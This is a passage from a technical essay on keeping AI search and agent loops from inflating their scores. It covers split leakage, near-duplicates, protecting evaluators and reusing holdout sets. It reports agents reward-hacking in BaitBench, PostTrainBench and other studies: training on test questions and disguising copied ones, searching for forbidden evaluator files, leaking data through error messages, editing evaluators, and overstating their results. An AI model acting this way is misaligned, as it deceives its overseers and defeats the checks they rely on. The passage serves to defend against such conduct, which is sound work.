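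The engineer should time the winner and the starting program in the same session. In the scientific tasks, the measured fraction of the chip's top speed at a single hidden size could shift by tens of percentage points between sessions, depending on the chip's temperature and what remained in its cache. Comparing today's winner with a baseline timed last week could therefore falsely show a regression or hide a real one.

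The 30% figure mixes failures that call for different responses. Excluding the two harmless failures lowers it to 26%, and also counting the four winners that passed because of a disclosed setting as failures raises it to 34%. A winner that is slow on some settings can share the work with the old program, as in the example above. One that gives wrong results must be repaired and given a new test, or discarded. If the strategy suits only evenly spread data, the next search needs more varied visible data. If the hardware was already at its limit, nothing is wrong with the winner, and the owner should pick a hidden setting with room for improvement before drawing any conclusion about transfer. Once a hidden setting has guided a repair or a new search, the next winner must be tested on a new hidden setting.

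## Splitting the data so that shortcuts cannot raise the score

A search loop that improves a prediction model usually tests it on rows held back from the same dataset, and most people choose those rows at random. Random selection works badly when the rows come in groups, such as repeated measurements of one patient, because a model can then do well on a test row by matching it to training rows from the same group. Kapoor and Narayanan (2022), in *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, collected 20 papers documenting errors in 17 fields that use machine learning. All 20 reported leakage, and the errors affected 329 papers. People made those errors without automated search, which has many more chances to exploit the same kinds of leakage.

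### One source on both sides of the split

*The need to approximate the use-case in clinical machine learning* (Saeb, Lonini and colleagues, 2017) gives a hypothetical example of four people who each walk at a constant speed. Two are healthy and walk at 1.0 and 0.4 metres per second. Two have Parkinson's disease and walk at 0.6 and 0.2. There are ten records of each person, and a random split puts some of each person's records in both the training and test data. A program can learn from the training data that the person who walks at 0.4 is healthy, and likewise for the other three, so it gets every test record right. But it has only learned to identify these four people, and it would do little better than a coin flip on a fifth.

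The effect is also large in real data. Saeb and colleagues trained a model to recognise six activities, such as walking and climbing stairs, from the phone sensors of 30 people. When they split the data by record, the error rate was about 2%, even with only two people in the dataset. When they split it by person, the error rate was 27% with two people and fell to about 7% with all 30. They also reviewed 62 papers that predicted clinical outcomes from phones or wearable sensors, and 28 had split by record.

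A more recent study, *Estimating blood pressure from the electrocardiogram* (Mousavi, Karimi and colleagues, 2025), used 124,427 recordings of the heart's electrical activity from 7,412 people. The correlation between predicted and actual blood pressure was between 0.56 and 0.65 when the data were split by recording, but between 0.29 and 0.38 when they were split by person. The two results aren't entirely comparable, because only the split by person limited each person to six recordings, and one person had contributed 3,689. But the models tested on new people were hardly better than a constant guess. For men's systolic pressure (the higher of the two numbers in a reading), their average error was 11.8 units, against 12.3 for always guessing the median.

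The remedy is to put all the records from one source on the same side of the split. The choice of source depends on what the model is claimed to do. If it will serve new hospitals, whole hospitals have to stay out of the training data. If it will predict the future condition of patients already in its training data, the same patients should appear on both sides, with their records split by time.

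Splitting by source makes the test less precise. With 5,000 records from 20 people, a test set of one fifth contains only four people, and one unusual person can change the result. *Using and understanding cross-validation strategies* (Little, Varoquaux and colleagues, 2017) describes two further problems. Withholding whole people can remove patterns that the model needed to learn, so the test may understate what it could do with more data. The split also leaves other shortcuts in place. If all the healthy people in a dataset are younger than the patients, a model can detect age instead of disease, whichever people are in the test set. Little suggests splitting the data both by person and by record, and treating an unexpected difference between the results as a warning. This takes little enough work to do before a search starts.

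### Near-duplicate rows

Near-duplicates cause the same problem, but they have no shared identifier to split on. *Do We Train on Test Data?* (2019) examined CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two standard collections of small images, and found that 3.3% of the test images in CIFAR-10 and 10% in CIFAR-100 had a near-duplicate in the training data.

Exact copies are easy to remove, because a program can compute a short fingerprint, or hash, of each file and delete files whose hashes match. Changing a single byte changes the hash, so this method misses copies that differ even slightly. *Measuring Duplication, Leakage, and Rendering Dependence in Malware-as-Image Benchmarks* (2026) found that between 13% and 17% of the images in three collections still duplicated the content of others after this kind of cleaning. Measuring the distance between examples finds more of these duplicates, but someone has to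 decide how small the distance must be for two examples to count as duplicates. For CIFAR, people inspected the candidate pairs by hand.

Cleaning the data isn't always worth the labour. *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024) found closely related training images for 269 of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images. Removing near-duplicates barely changed the accuracy of the models tested, as expected with so few images involved. On one of the malware collections, the drop after cleaning was 0.49 points with a margin of 0.57, so it may have been zero.

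But these figures come from ordinary training, and a search loop may keep a change that adds only a tenth of a point. Suppose a model misclassifies a fifth of the CIFAR-100 test images that have duplicates. A candidate that copied the duplicates' labels could gain up to two points without being any better on new images.

### Labels that trial and error can fit

An agent that can read the test labels can copy them into its program. If it can't read them but can submit unlimited guesses, it can still fit them by trial and error. Suppose the labels of 20 test rows are coin flips. The best of 100 random sets of guesses will typically get 15 or 16 right, an accuracy of nearly 80%. With 20,000 rows, the best of 100 will get about 51%.

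The test set should be large, and the labels should stay on a machine that the agent can't reach and that returns only a score. This setup requires a separate scoring service and prevents the agent from studying the individual rows it got wrong. The loop's owner still has to limit how many scores the agent receives.

### The BaitBench tasks

*BaitBench* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, August 2026) tests how often AI agents use these three kinds of leak when they are free to ignore them. It consists of three synthetic prediction tasks, each with one planted shortcut. Every row has 50 numeric features and a target to predict. The datasets contain 100, 10,000 or 100,000 rows, with 80% for training and 20% in a public test set that supplies the visible score. Another set, hidden from the agent, lacks the shortcut.

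| Task | Shortcut on the public set | Hidden set | Rate of reward hacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity overlap | Look up the known targets of the same source | New sources | 82.5% |
| Near-duplicates | Copy the target of an almost identical training row | Rows without duplicates | 72.5% |
| No signal | Fit labels that are coin flips | New coin flips | 16.3% |

The agents worked in a loop modelled on autoresearch, with a read-only evaluator. The test labels were in a file on the same machine, and the instructions forbade using them except through the evaluator. Seven agents each had 180 runs, half with these instructions alone and half with an added rule about validity.

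Two AI judges, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, then read the evidence from each run and decided whether the submitted program involved reward hacking. On average, the judges found reward hacking in 57.1% of the 1,258 runs.

### Why lookup beats honest regression

In the entity-overlap task, every row comes from an "entity", which could be a person or a device. The target is

y = βx + b + noise

where x stands for the features, β for fixed coefficients and b for an offset that belongs to the entity. The offset has nothing to do with the features. Take a single feature, set β = 2, leave out the noise, and suppose the training data cover four devices:

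| Device | x | Offset b | Target y |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | +3 | 5 |
| B | 1 | −3 | −1 |
| C | −1 | +3 | 1 |
| D | −1 | −3 | −5 |

The offsets cancel out, so regression on x finds the line y = 2x, which predicts 2 for A and B and −2 for C and D. Each prediction is off by 3. A program that looks up each device's earlier target makes no error, so it scores much better on a public test set with the same four devices.

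A new device has x = 1 and an offset of −3, so its target is −1. Regression predicts 2 and is wrong by 3, as before. The lookup program has no entry for the device. If it copies A, which has the same x, it predicts 5 and is wrong by 6. If it copies B, it is right by chance. Over many new devices with offsets of +3 or −3, the lookup program's root-mean-square error (RMSE, a measure of typical error size) is √((6² + 0²) ÷ 2), or about 4.2, compared with 3 for regression.

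In BaitBench, the features explain about 40% of the variance of the target, the offset another 40% and noise 20%. Each entity has four training rows and one public test row. If the target has a standard deviation of 1, the best possible regression has an error of √(0.4 + 0.2), or 0.77, on both test sets. A lookup program that averages an entity's four training targets has an error of √(0.2 + 0.2/4), or 0.5, on the public set, but 1.0 on the hidden set if it falls back on the overall average there. A loop that keeps the program with the lower public error will therefore choose the lookup program, which does worse on the hidden set.

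A third program would use regression and add a learned offset only for entities in its training data. Its error would be about 0.5 on the public set and 0.77 on the hidden one. Its owner could safely use it on new devices, where it does as well as regression alone, but would be wrong to promise an error of 0.5 there.

The near-duplicate task works in much the same way, except that the copied target is exact. Copying gives an error of zero on the public set, where regression without copying cannot be expected to do better than 0.8. The duplicates are easy to find because, by the published constants, two copies are typically about 0.15 apart across the 50 features, while two unrelated rows are about 10 apart.

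### Reading the 57.1%

The rate fell as the dataset grew, from 70.7% at 100 rows to 52.7% at 10,000 and 47.9% at 100,000, though it did not fall on the entity-overlap task. Prasad and colleagues suggest that the legitimate signal is easier to fit with more data. Another possible reason is that, at 100 rows, an ordinary regression can pick up the leak without using the identifiers. The training data come from only 20 entities at that size, and a linear formula with 50 coefficients can match 20 targets exactly, including the offsets.

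The judges were told to count "ordinary optimization" as reward hacking if it ended in a gap between the two test sets, so such a program qualified. This is close to the broad definition of Skalse and colleagues. Both judges called 681 runs hacking, and in 409 of these at least one judge found the exploit directly in the submitted code. In the other 272, neither did. The 57.1% figure is a good estimate of how often the visible score was misleading, but it probably overestimates how often an agent chose to cheat.

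The gaps between public and hidden scores were much larger in runs judged as hacking. On the two regression tasks, the median increase in RMSE from the public to the hidden set was 1.005 for those runs and 0.012 for the others. On the no-signal task, the median drop in accuracy was 25 points for hacking runs and half a point for the others. But the judges saw the hidden scores before they decided, so these gaps aren't independent evidence that the verdicts were correct.

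The two judges agreed on 93.6% of runs, and a third model from a different developer put the overall hacking rate at 59.5%. The two judges agreed much less on the no-signal task, where one found hacking in 11.7% of runs and the other in 21.0%. Each judge agreed with human reviewers on 19 of 25 cases, most of which were difficult.

Agents named the shortcut or questioned the method in their own notes in 59.3% of the 681 runs, according to another AI model's reading of the notes. In 42.7% of runs the agent presented the shortcut as a success, and in 16.6% it called the method invalid, leaky or otherwise questionable. The total rises to 92.4% if it includes general remarks about overfitting, which many careful programmers would make about any model. An owner who reads the final write-up would learn of the problem in a fair number of cases, but couldn't rely on the write-up to reveal it.

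### What instructions changed

Under the validity rule, a better score did not count if it came from leakage, duplication, entity overlap or another shortcut specific to the benchmark, so the rule named the planted shortcuts almost outright. An agent that suspected such a shortcut had to drop the experiment and report the problem.

| Agent | Hacking rate without the rule | With the rule |
|---|---|---|
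| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.9% | 73.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.9% | 65.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 67.8% | 62.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 66.1% | 58.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 62.2% | 37.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 51.1% | 59.4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 20.5% | 21.1% |
| All | 60.2% | 54.0% |

The rule lowered the rate by 6.2 points on average, and GPT-5.4 accounts for more than half of that drop. DeepSeek's increase could be chance. Kimi's low rate is weak evidence of its honesty, because more than half of its runs logged no experiments. Among the runs that logged some, the rate was 46.8%. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have since released newer models, so the table is a poor guide to what current agents would do.

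The rule had a clearer effect on what agents wrote. Prasad and colleagues compared matched pairs of runs in which the agent hacked both with and without the rule. With the rule, the share of runs in which the agent openly questioned its method before submitting the program anyway rose from 9.7% to 26.5%. The rule is worth including because it takes no effort to add and produces more warnings, but the owner still needs a split without the shortcut.

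Asking the agent to reflect more did not help. In a further test with four of the models, the agent had to mark every experiment as valid, invalid or unsure, give a reason, and never keep one it had marked invalid. Among runs with at least one logged experiment, the rate was 56.3% with this requirement and 55.6% without it. With about 70 runs in each group, the test could have missed a moderate effect.

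In early trials, Prasad and colleagues ran the original autoresearch with five agents, some of them under pressure to produce impressive results, and saw no clear cheating. They credited its strict routine, which gives agents detailed instructions and requires them to log everything. That explanation looks doubtful because BaitBench has much the same routine and a high rate of hacking. A simpler explanation is that autoresearch offers many honest ways to lower the score and no easy shortcut in the data.

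### Did the agents only do as asked?

The task instructions told the agents that "the goal is simple: get the lowest rmse". They did not mention that the program would later encounter new entities, and the data included the identifiers. Someone who expected to keep predicting for the same devices ought to use those identifiers. So the objection that the agents merely did as asked seems largely right for the entity-overlap task without the validity rule. Many of these runs would not count as reward hacking under Li and colleagues' narrow definition, which requires subverting the measurement.

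The objection is much weaker for the runs with the rule, because those agents were told to discard anything that depended on entity overlap or duplication. Failing to notice the shortcut was not disobedience, but in about 60 runs among the matched pairs alone, the agent disobeyed by submitting a method it had itself called invalid.

The 16.3% excludes some rule-breaking on the no-signal task. Agents frequently read the forbidden test labels and used them to compare candidates, but the judges did not count this as hacking if the final program contained no trace of it and scored near chance on the hidden set.

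The objection is a criticism of the public test set, which rewarded something the owner of such a loop would not want. If whole devices are held out of the training data and appear only in the public test, looking them up gains nothing, and an agent that only tries to lower the error has to work on what transfers to new devices.

### Leakage when agents train language models

Splitting by source is harder when the training data can be anything on the internet. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gave agents ten hours on one GPU to train a small language model for a particular benchmark. It used seven benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics, coding and health advice, and four base models, which had learned to continue text but not to follow instructions. The agents could search the web and choose any method, but the rules forbade training on the test data, changing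 the evaluator or substituting another model.

According to the conference abstract of *PostTrainBench*, the best agent averaged 27.9%, well below the 51.1% scored by the developers' own instruction-following versions of the same models.

Some agents openly broke the rule on test data. MiniMax M2.5 trained its model on all 448 questions of GPQA, a science benchmark, so that it would memorise them. Claude Opus 4.6 copied coding problems into its training script as "synthetic" examples and in one case renamed the functions, which made the copying harder to see. It also studied which test questions its model had failed and wrote training examples aimed at those failures.

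Other cases may have been accidents. Opus used a public training set containing problems derived from the coding benchmark HumanEval. GPT-5.1 Codex Max repeatedly trained on the test questions of BFCL, a benchmark for using software tools, because the public copy stores them under the name "train". The loop's owner could have prevented the BFCL case by opening the file beforehand.

An AI judge based on GPT-5.1 Codex caught these cases by reading the code from each run. It checked for test data in the training set and for forbidden models, and a flagged run received the untrained model's score. In an audit of the more recently added agents, the judge raised 23 contamination flags across five agents. Opus 4.6 had 12 flags in 84 runs (14%), eight of them on HumanEval. GPT-5.3 Codex had one that mattered, and Gemini 3.1 Pro had none. Rank and colleagues acknowledge that the judge may miss violations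 or flag clean runs, but they give no error rate. Several agents had described what they were doing in code comments, and violations would presumably be harder to catch without such comments.

The evidence that more capable models cheat more is weak. Rank and colleagues see a link because Opus had both the highest score and the most flags, but Gemini 3.1 Pro had the second-highest score and no flags. These rates also depend heavily on the task. Gemini 3.1 Pro hacked in 62% of its BaitBench runs, where the shortcut was a statistical pattern and half the runs had no rule mentioning it.

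Explicit bans seem to deter the most obvious cheating. Prasad and colleagues ran PostTrainBench on HumanEval with and without the rules against specific cheats. Cheating occurred in none of the four runs with the rules and in four of the five without them. One of the runs with cheating raised the smallest model's score to 99.4% in two hours, while the developers' own versions of the four models average 71.5%. The runs differed in length and in the model trained, so the comparison is rough.

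A model can also stop following a rule during a long run. After two and a half hours, GPT-5.1 Codex Max wrote that it was not allowed to generate training data with OpenAI's paid service. At about seven hours, after several failed attempts at training, it did so anyway. Rank and colleagues think the rule was probably no longer in the model's context.

According to Prasad and colleagues, the script that agents could run during the ten hours used the benchmark's own test questions. A memorised answer therefore raised both the visible score and the final one, and the only way to detect it was to inspect the code. New questions that had never been online would have revealed memorisation through a drop in the score, but someone would have to write and check a few hundred of them for each benchmark.

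## Keeping test cases and scoring code away from the agent

Splitting the data carefully achieves little if the agent can open the test file. In many search loops, the evaluator is ordinary code in a folder on the same computer. The agent needs to know the objective, the constraints and what the score means, but reading the folder also gives it the fixed test cases and the exact scoring code. A program can fit those without getting any better at the task.

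*Where Autonomy Belongs* (Ai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applies this distinction in EvoTrias, a plugin that turns a coding agent such as Claude Code into a search loop. The agent receives a public contract covering the objective, the constraints, the meaning of the metrics, the time limits and the number of attempts. When it submits a program, it learns whether the program was valid, what it scored and a few summary metrics. Everything else about the evaluator stays private. The contract also needs checking, because a description that names a hidden setting reveals it to the agent, as three of Gallego's descriptions did.

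### Three levels of protection

Telling the agent not to look at the test cases or scoring code is the weakest protection, though agents often obey. *AgenticEvolve* (Peng, Lan and colleagues, 2026) reports an audit of 90 runs in which 120 error messages revealed the evaluator's location, and no agent used it. In a later set of runs, however, one agent's script searched the computer for the evaluator's source code and tried to load it, despite instructions to stay inside the agent's own folder. The script found nothing. Ai and colleagues publish a log in which an agent tried to open the evaluator's file although its prompt explicitly forbade it. A loop may make thousands of tool calls in a night, so even a rare lapse is likely to happen eventually.

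In the case that Ai and colleagues logged, a permission check refused the request. Blocking file access this way is the next level. EvoTrias runs a check before every tool call, refuses to read, list or search the evaluator's files, and allows only a short list of commands. The limit on commands is necessary because an agent with an unrestricted command line can read a file in many ways. Ai and colleagues found that in the public code of CORAL, a rival system of long-running coding agents, one tool had a rule against reading the private folder but the command line had no restrictions.

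An agent can also get around a file block through the candidate programs it writes, because the evaluator has to run them and may do so where they can reach the test data. Peng and colleagues had to replace a set of runs for this reason. The agent was searching for the equation behind a dataset, in a version of the system that gave it no access to the data. After an error message revealed the evaluator's location, the next candidates found the data file, ran calculations on it and sent the results back in further error messages. The answer then spread to two parallel searches. Peng and colleagues now return only the type of error and where it occurred, plus a short message if the evaluator itself rejects the program.

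The strongest arrangement is a separate scoring service that runs where neither the agent nor its programs can reach the private files, and returns only a result. *MELD* (2026) describes a system that keeps its evaluators and test labels outside the agent's workspace and restores the protected scoring files before each validation. In its language-modelling task, which resembles autoresearch, the training program finds nothing at the validation text's usual location, and only the outside scorer can read the text.

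Scores still reveal some information about the hidden cases. In three of the experiments that Peng and colleagues audited, agents tried to reconstruct the cases from the returned scores, for example by guessing the random seed used to generate them. One agent concluded that it had succeeded, but only 1.1% of its values matched, no better than chance. The attempt was reasonable because the task description explained how to generate the cases and left out only the seed. The signal-processing evaluator that Ai and colleagues use starts its seeds at 42, which is one of the first numbers anyone would try. A long random seed, stored with the private files, would be harder to guess and no more work to use.

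An owner who picks a ready-made system should check its defaults. Ai and colleagues found that AdaEvolve and EvoX include the evaluator's source code in some prompts, and that CORAL's instructions invite the agent to read it.

### An experiment with exposed evaluators

Ai and colleagues measured the effect of this exposure on a signal-processing task, in which a program must remove noise from a signal without distorting it. The score combines several measures, including smoothness and how closely the output follows the true signal. The original evaluator uses five fixed signals, each from a different family (such as a rising wave or a series of steps). The signals all differ in length, so a program could identify each one by its length alone.

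The experiment compared CORAL with one agent, CORAL with four agents in parallel, and EvoTrias. Each system ran three times with the evaluator exposed and three times with it protected. The final programs were then scored on the original signals and on two new sets. The fresh set has 25 signals from the same five families, with the same type of noise. The shifted set has 20 signals from ten families, with other types of noise and other settings.

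| System | Evaluator | Original signals | Fresh signals | Shifted signals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORAL, one agent | Exposed | 0.793 | 0.750 | 0.705 |
| CORAL, one agent | Protected | 0.664 | 0.646 | 0.639 |
| CORAL, four agents | Exposed | 0.789 | 0.756 | 0.711 |
| CORAL, four agents | Protected | 0.708 | 0.716 | 0.731 |
| EvoTrias | Exposed | 0.803 | 0.745 | 0.721 |
| EvoTrias | Protected | 0.733 | 0.732 | 0.741 |

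Exposure raised the score by an average of 0.093 on the original signals, 0.052 on the fresh ones and only 0.009 on the shifted ones. The protected programs averaged about 0.70 on all three sets, so the new signals were not simply harder. The exposed programs averaged 0.80 on the original signals, 0.75 on the fresh ones and 0.71 on the shifted ones. An owner with an exposed evaluator would therefore have overestimated how well the winning program would do on new signals, while the protected score predicted this fairly well.

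The average of 0.009 combines one gain and two losses. CORAL with one agent gained 0.066 on the shifted signals, about half of its gain on the original ones. The other two systems each lost 0.020.

Those two losses could easily be chance. In another experiment in the same paper, three protected runs of EvoTrias on this task averaged 0.760 on the original signals, compared with 0.733 here, a difference larger than 0.020. CORAL's gain of 0.066 is also uncertain, since three of its protected runs with a longer time limit had a standard deviation of 0.059. The score inflation on the original signals is more convincing, because it appears in all three systems and is at least 0.070 in each.

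Ai and colleagues were testing a central feature of their own design, and they also built the protected version of CORAL. Their experiment compares agents that couldn't read the evaluator with agents whose prompts encouraged them to read it, as CORAL's do by default. The effect might be smaller if the evaluator were unprotected but the prompts didn't encourage agents to read it. Ai and colleagues did report CORAL's gain of 0.066, even though it fits badly with their case for protection.

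They also tried exposure on the circle-packing problem, where it changed the score by less than 1%, as one would expect when the visible test is the whole task. But 1% of the best known sum is about 0.026, roughly 14 times AlphaEvolve's improvement to the record, so this result doesn't rule out a meaningful effect.

### Does reading the evaluator help?

One argument for exposure is that an agent writes better programs if it knows exactly how they will be scored. The results on fresh signals give this some support, since exposure helped all three systems there, by 0.104, 0.040 and 0.013. A user whose signals always came from these five families might have been better off with the exposed programs.

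But part of that gain may not be real. All three sets of signals use the same scoring code, so a trick that exploits the scoring formula still raises scores on new signals without improving the filter. One exposed program by CORAL adjusted the end of its output to remove one of the score's penalties. It also identified each signal's family and applied a filter that, according to a comment in the code, the agent had tuned "against the grader's fixed seeds". This program scored 0.809 on the original signals and 0.688 on the shifted ones. A protected EvoTrias program, which estimated the noise afresh for each signal, scored 0.719 and 0.730. The two programs come from different systems, and Ai and colleagues chose them as illustrations, so the comparison doesn't measure the effect of exposure.

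An agent can also learn about a task without seeing the test cases by making its own. Peng and colleagues tested this on two problems, including packing items into bins as the items arrive. The task description specified that each sequence has 120 items, with sizes drawn evenly from 20 to 100, and that each bin holds 150, but the test sequences were hidden. Between submissions, the agent could write and run up to ten experiments. In a control version, it could only submit programs and see their scores.

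One agent first generated 400 sequences and checked where a standard rule wasted space. The rule puts each item into the fullest bin that still has room for it. More than half of the waste was in bins with less than 20 units left, too little for any item. The agent designed a rule to avoid such leftovers and tuned it on its own sequences. On the hidden sequences, the first program it submitted reduced the excess over the theoretical minimum number of bins from 6.6% to 5.4%.

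Over five runs with each of three models, the final programs averaged 3.4% to 4.5% above the minimum on the hidden sequences, compared with 5.5% to 6.3% for the control version. On a public set that played no part in the search, they averaged 2.9% to 4.1%, compared with 5.1% to 5.6% for the control. The final programs therefore kept their advantage on new cases, but the public set has the same range of item sizes, so it doesn't show how they perform on a different range. Peng and colleagues did not include a version with an exposed evaluator, and their agents cost several times as much to run as the control version's.

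I would therefore describe the scoring formula in words in the task description and let the agent generate practice cases, but keep the real test cases and scoring code private. The agent then loses anything it might have learned from reading the code, and no experiment here isolates how much this matters. The agent can also still exploit a weakness in the formula, which only a better formula can prevent.

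### Changing the evaluator

Some agents can edit the evaluator as well as read it. *RewardHackingAgents* (Atinafu and Cohen, 2026) studies both evaluator tampering, where the agent changes the code that computes or reports the score, and train/test leakage, where the training program reads held-out data. The agents in the study edited small machine-learning projects that predicted credit risk, recognised images or classified sentences as positive or negative.

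Atinafu and Cohen compare the score from the agent's copy of the evaluator with a trusted score. When they lock the evaluator, a clean copy outside the agent's workspace computes the trusted score, and only that score counts. They also check whether the evaluator file has changed and log which files the training program opens. They tested four conditions, first with scripted attacks that tried both kinds of cheating every time, and then with ordinary agents told only to improve the metric.

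| Condition | Scripted tampering succeeded | Scripted leakage succeeded | Ordinary agents' runs compromised |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 100% | 100% | about 50% |
| Trusted scoring only | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Test data blocked during training only | 100% | 0% | about 50% |
| Both protections | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The scripted attacks mainly confirm that each protection stops the attack it targets and has no effect on the other. This is still a useful warning for an owner who has hidden the test labels but left the scoring script editable, or the reverse.

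The ordinary agents changed the evaluator in about half of their runs, and the logs contain no attempt to read the held-out data. These rates are a poor guide to current agents because the two models, TinyLlama and a Qwen model with seven billion parameters, are small and old. The 50% figure also combines two agent designs, so one design could have edited the evaluator in nearly every run and the other in almost none. The log can miss files that the training program reads by starting a second program, so some reads of the held-out data may have gone unrecorded.

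With ordinary agents, locking the evaluator made the median run 25% to 31% longer. With a control agent that changed nothing, both protections together added about 2%. The control agent's reported score differed from the trusted one in 11 of 240 unprotected runs even though the evaluator was unchanged, so a small mismatch alone does not prove tampering.

### The AI CUDA Engineer

A search can also defeat an evaluator without editing it. In February 2025, the Japanese company Sakana AI presented the AI CUDA Engineer, a system that uses language models to write GPU kernels and improve them over many rounds. In its technical report, Sakana AI said that the system sped up 186 of 250 tasks, with a median speedup of 1.52×, and that some operations ran at least 50 times as fast as in PyTorch. The company's headline claim was a speedup of 10 to 100 times.

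Kowatek's *Sakana walks back claims that its AI can dramatically speed up model* reports that users soon tried the published kernels and one measured a threefold slowdown, which Lucas Beyer, a researcher at OpenAI, attributed to a bug in the code. The evaluation code had a memory-handling flaw, which the system had used in a number of cases to avoid the correctness check.

Sakana AI acknowledged the problem within days. *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025) quotes the company as saying that evolutionary search with language models "can also find ways to trick the verification sandbox". The company later published *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, which criticises existing kernel benchmarks for exploitable loopholes and introduces a stricter one with more varied tests.

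Hiding the scoring code would not have fixed this flaw, because a loop that tries enough kernels can run into it by accident. Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* describes similar faults, including one that let kernels pass without doing any work because of how the test reused memory. The maintainers fixed the tests and added guidelines for judging whether a claimed speedup is physically plausible. Gallego's scores provide such a check, because a score above 1 would mean that the kernel had exceeded the chip's maximum speed.

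### Google's advice on evaluators

Google Cloud's *Reward hacking prevention* advises customers who write evaluators for AlphaEvolve to put the scoring logic in a separate file that the model cannot see and to check that the code outside the editable part has not changed. It also recommends that the evaluator reject programs that call functions that access the operating system or inspect other code. The evaluator should run each program twice on the same input to check that the outputs match. It should also flag any program that finishes within microseconds, because that program has probably stored the answer.

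The same page recommends using fixed random seeds and testing the winner on held-out data after the search. Fixed seeds make scores comparable because every candidate is scored on the same cases, but the final test has to use different cases.

Google Cloud's *Evaluator implementation patterns* says an evaluator should check first whether the program runs and is safe to run, then whether its results are correct and respect the constraints, and finally how well it performs. It recommends partial credit, so that a program that passes four tests out of five scores 0.8, because the score then shows progress toward a working program. Gallego's evaluator is stricter and gives zero for any wrong output. Partial credit may well help a search that starts far from a working program. But if the score also rewards speed, a fast program with one wrong answer could beat a slower correct one. Google advises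 making the penalty for broken constraints very large, and an owner can also reject any winner that fails a correctness test.

An incomplete score is dangerous even when it is hidden from the agent. *Let the Barbarians In* (2025) describes a search for a program that spreads the work of a model's "experts", its specialised sub-networks, evenly over several processors. The search achieved an excellent balance by giving 97% of the experts a weight of zero. The paper recommends restricting which code the program-writing model may change, so that some wrong results become impossible. It also suggests varied tests, a separate validation set and a penalty for long programs, which discourages lists of special cases.

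### Answers outside the evaluator

In SWE-bench Pro and SWE-bench Multilingual, agents must repair real bugs in public software whose developers have already published the fixes. Jain describes in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* how Cursor tested what happens when agents cannot look up those fixes. Cursor makes an AI code editor and sells one of the models in the comparison, Composer 2.5.

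In the standard setup, agents could search the web and the project's recorded history. Cursor's strict setup removed the history until scoring and blocked the network, except for approved sites for installing software packages. The table shows how far pass rates fell.

| Model | Fall on SWE-bench Pro | Fall on SWE-bench Multilingual |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | under 1 point | under 1 point |
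| Claude Opus 4.8 (max) | 14.1 points (87.1% to 73.0%) | 9.1 points |
| Composer 2.5 | 20.7 points (74.7% to 54.0%) | 7.5 points |

Cursor also had an AI auditor read the logs of 731 standard runs by Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro. The auditor judged that in 63% of the successful runs, the agent had retrieved the known repair instead of working it out. These runs covered about 55 of every 100 bugs in the test. Opus could apparently have repaired most of those bugs unaided, because its score fell by only 14 points in the strict setup. Some of that drop may also have come from losing access to online documentation, which the strict setup blocked too.

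Jain concludes that newer, more capable models do this far more often. That holds for the Claude models but not for the OpenAI models, whose scores on SWE-bench Multilingual fell by 3.8 points for GPT-5.4 and 3.4 for GPT-5.5, both at their highest listed setting. Cursor has a commercial interest in the result, and Jain recommends its private benchmark as an alternative. But Cursor's own model had the largest fall on SWE-bench Pro, which makes the result more credible. The SWE-bench project has since removed the later history from its test environments, and Cursor's copies predated that change.

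Whether a search loop needs the same isolation depends on what its result is meant to show. A company that only wants faster code should welcome a published improvement that it may legally use. If the result is meant to show what an AI system can discover, the owner has to block the agent's access to the web and the project's later history. Jain adds that the model tried to find the known repair more often when the prompt told it to keep working without stopping. Karpathy gives the agent in autoresearch much the same instruction.

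## Deciding how much score feedback the search receives

An agent that cannot reach the test cases, the scoring code or the published answers still learns from its scores. A hidden test stays hidden only as long as its results don't influence the search. Suppose an engineer runs the current best program on a hidden test every evening and returns to an older version whenever the score is disappointing. The agent never sees the hidden score, but the engineer's decisions reveal some information about it. After a month, the surviving program may be one that just happens to do well on that test.

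The damage can be negligible or total, depending on the tests and the feedback. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014) opened adaptive data analysis, the field that covers this problem. Its subject is how far results hold when each analysis depends on earlier answers from the same data.

### A fixed list of candidates

The safe case is a list of k candidates that someone wrote down before collecting the test data. Each candidate's score is an average over n test examples, with each example scored between 0 and 1. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, limits the chance that one such score is off by more than ε. With k candidates, the chance that at least one score is that far off is at most k times as large:

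chance of an error above ε ≤ 2k × exp(−2ε²n)

With 10,000 test examples and a 5% chance of failure, the margin of error is 1.4 percentage points for one candidate, 2.0 for 100 candidates and 2.5 for 10,000. Testing many candidates on the same test set reduces precision only a little if they are all chosen in advance.

### When candidates depend on earlier scores

The calculation is no longer valid once a candidate depends on earlier scores, because that candidate is not independent of the test examples. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) demonstrates this with an attack on the public leaderboard of a machine-learning contest. The contestant submits many random sets of guesses, keeps those that score above 50%, and uses their majority vote for each label.

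Suppose a test set has 4,000 labels, all coin flips, and receives 1,000 random submissions. The best single submission will typically get about 52.5% right. A majority vote of the submissions that scored above 50% will get about 61% right, although it would get only 50% on new labels. Only the vote uses the earlier scores. With k submissions and n labels, voting inflates the score in proportion to √(k/n), while the best score from a fixed list exceeds 50% by a margin that grows only with √(log k).

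The same thing can happen without an attack, even when an analyst uses the holdout set in a way most people would call careful. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) simulated a common routine on pure noise. The training and holdout sets each had 10,000 examples, with 10,000 random features and a coin-flip label. The analyst used the holdout set only to check individual features, keeping those that correlated with the label in the same direction in both sets. The analyst then picked the 500 with the strongest correlations in the training data and combined them in a simple classifier. It scored over 63% on the holdout set, although its true accuracy was 50%.

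### The reusable holdout

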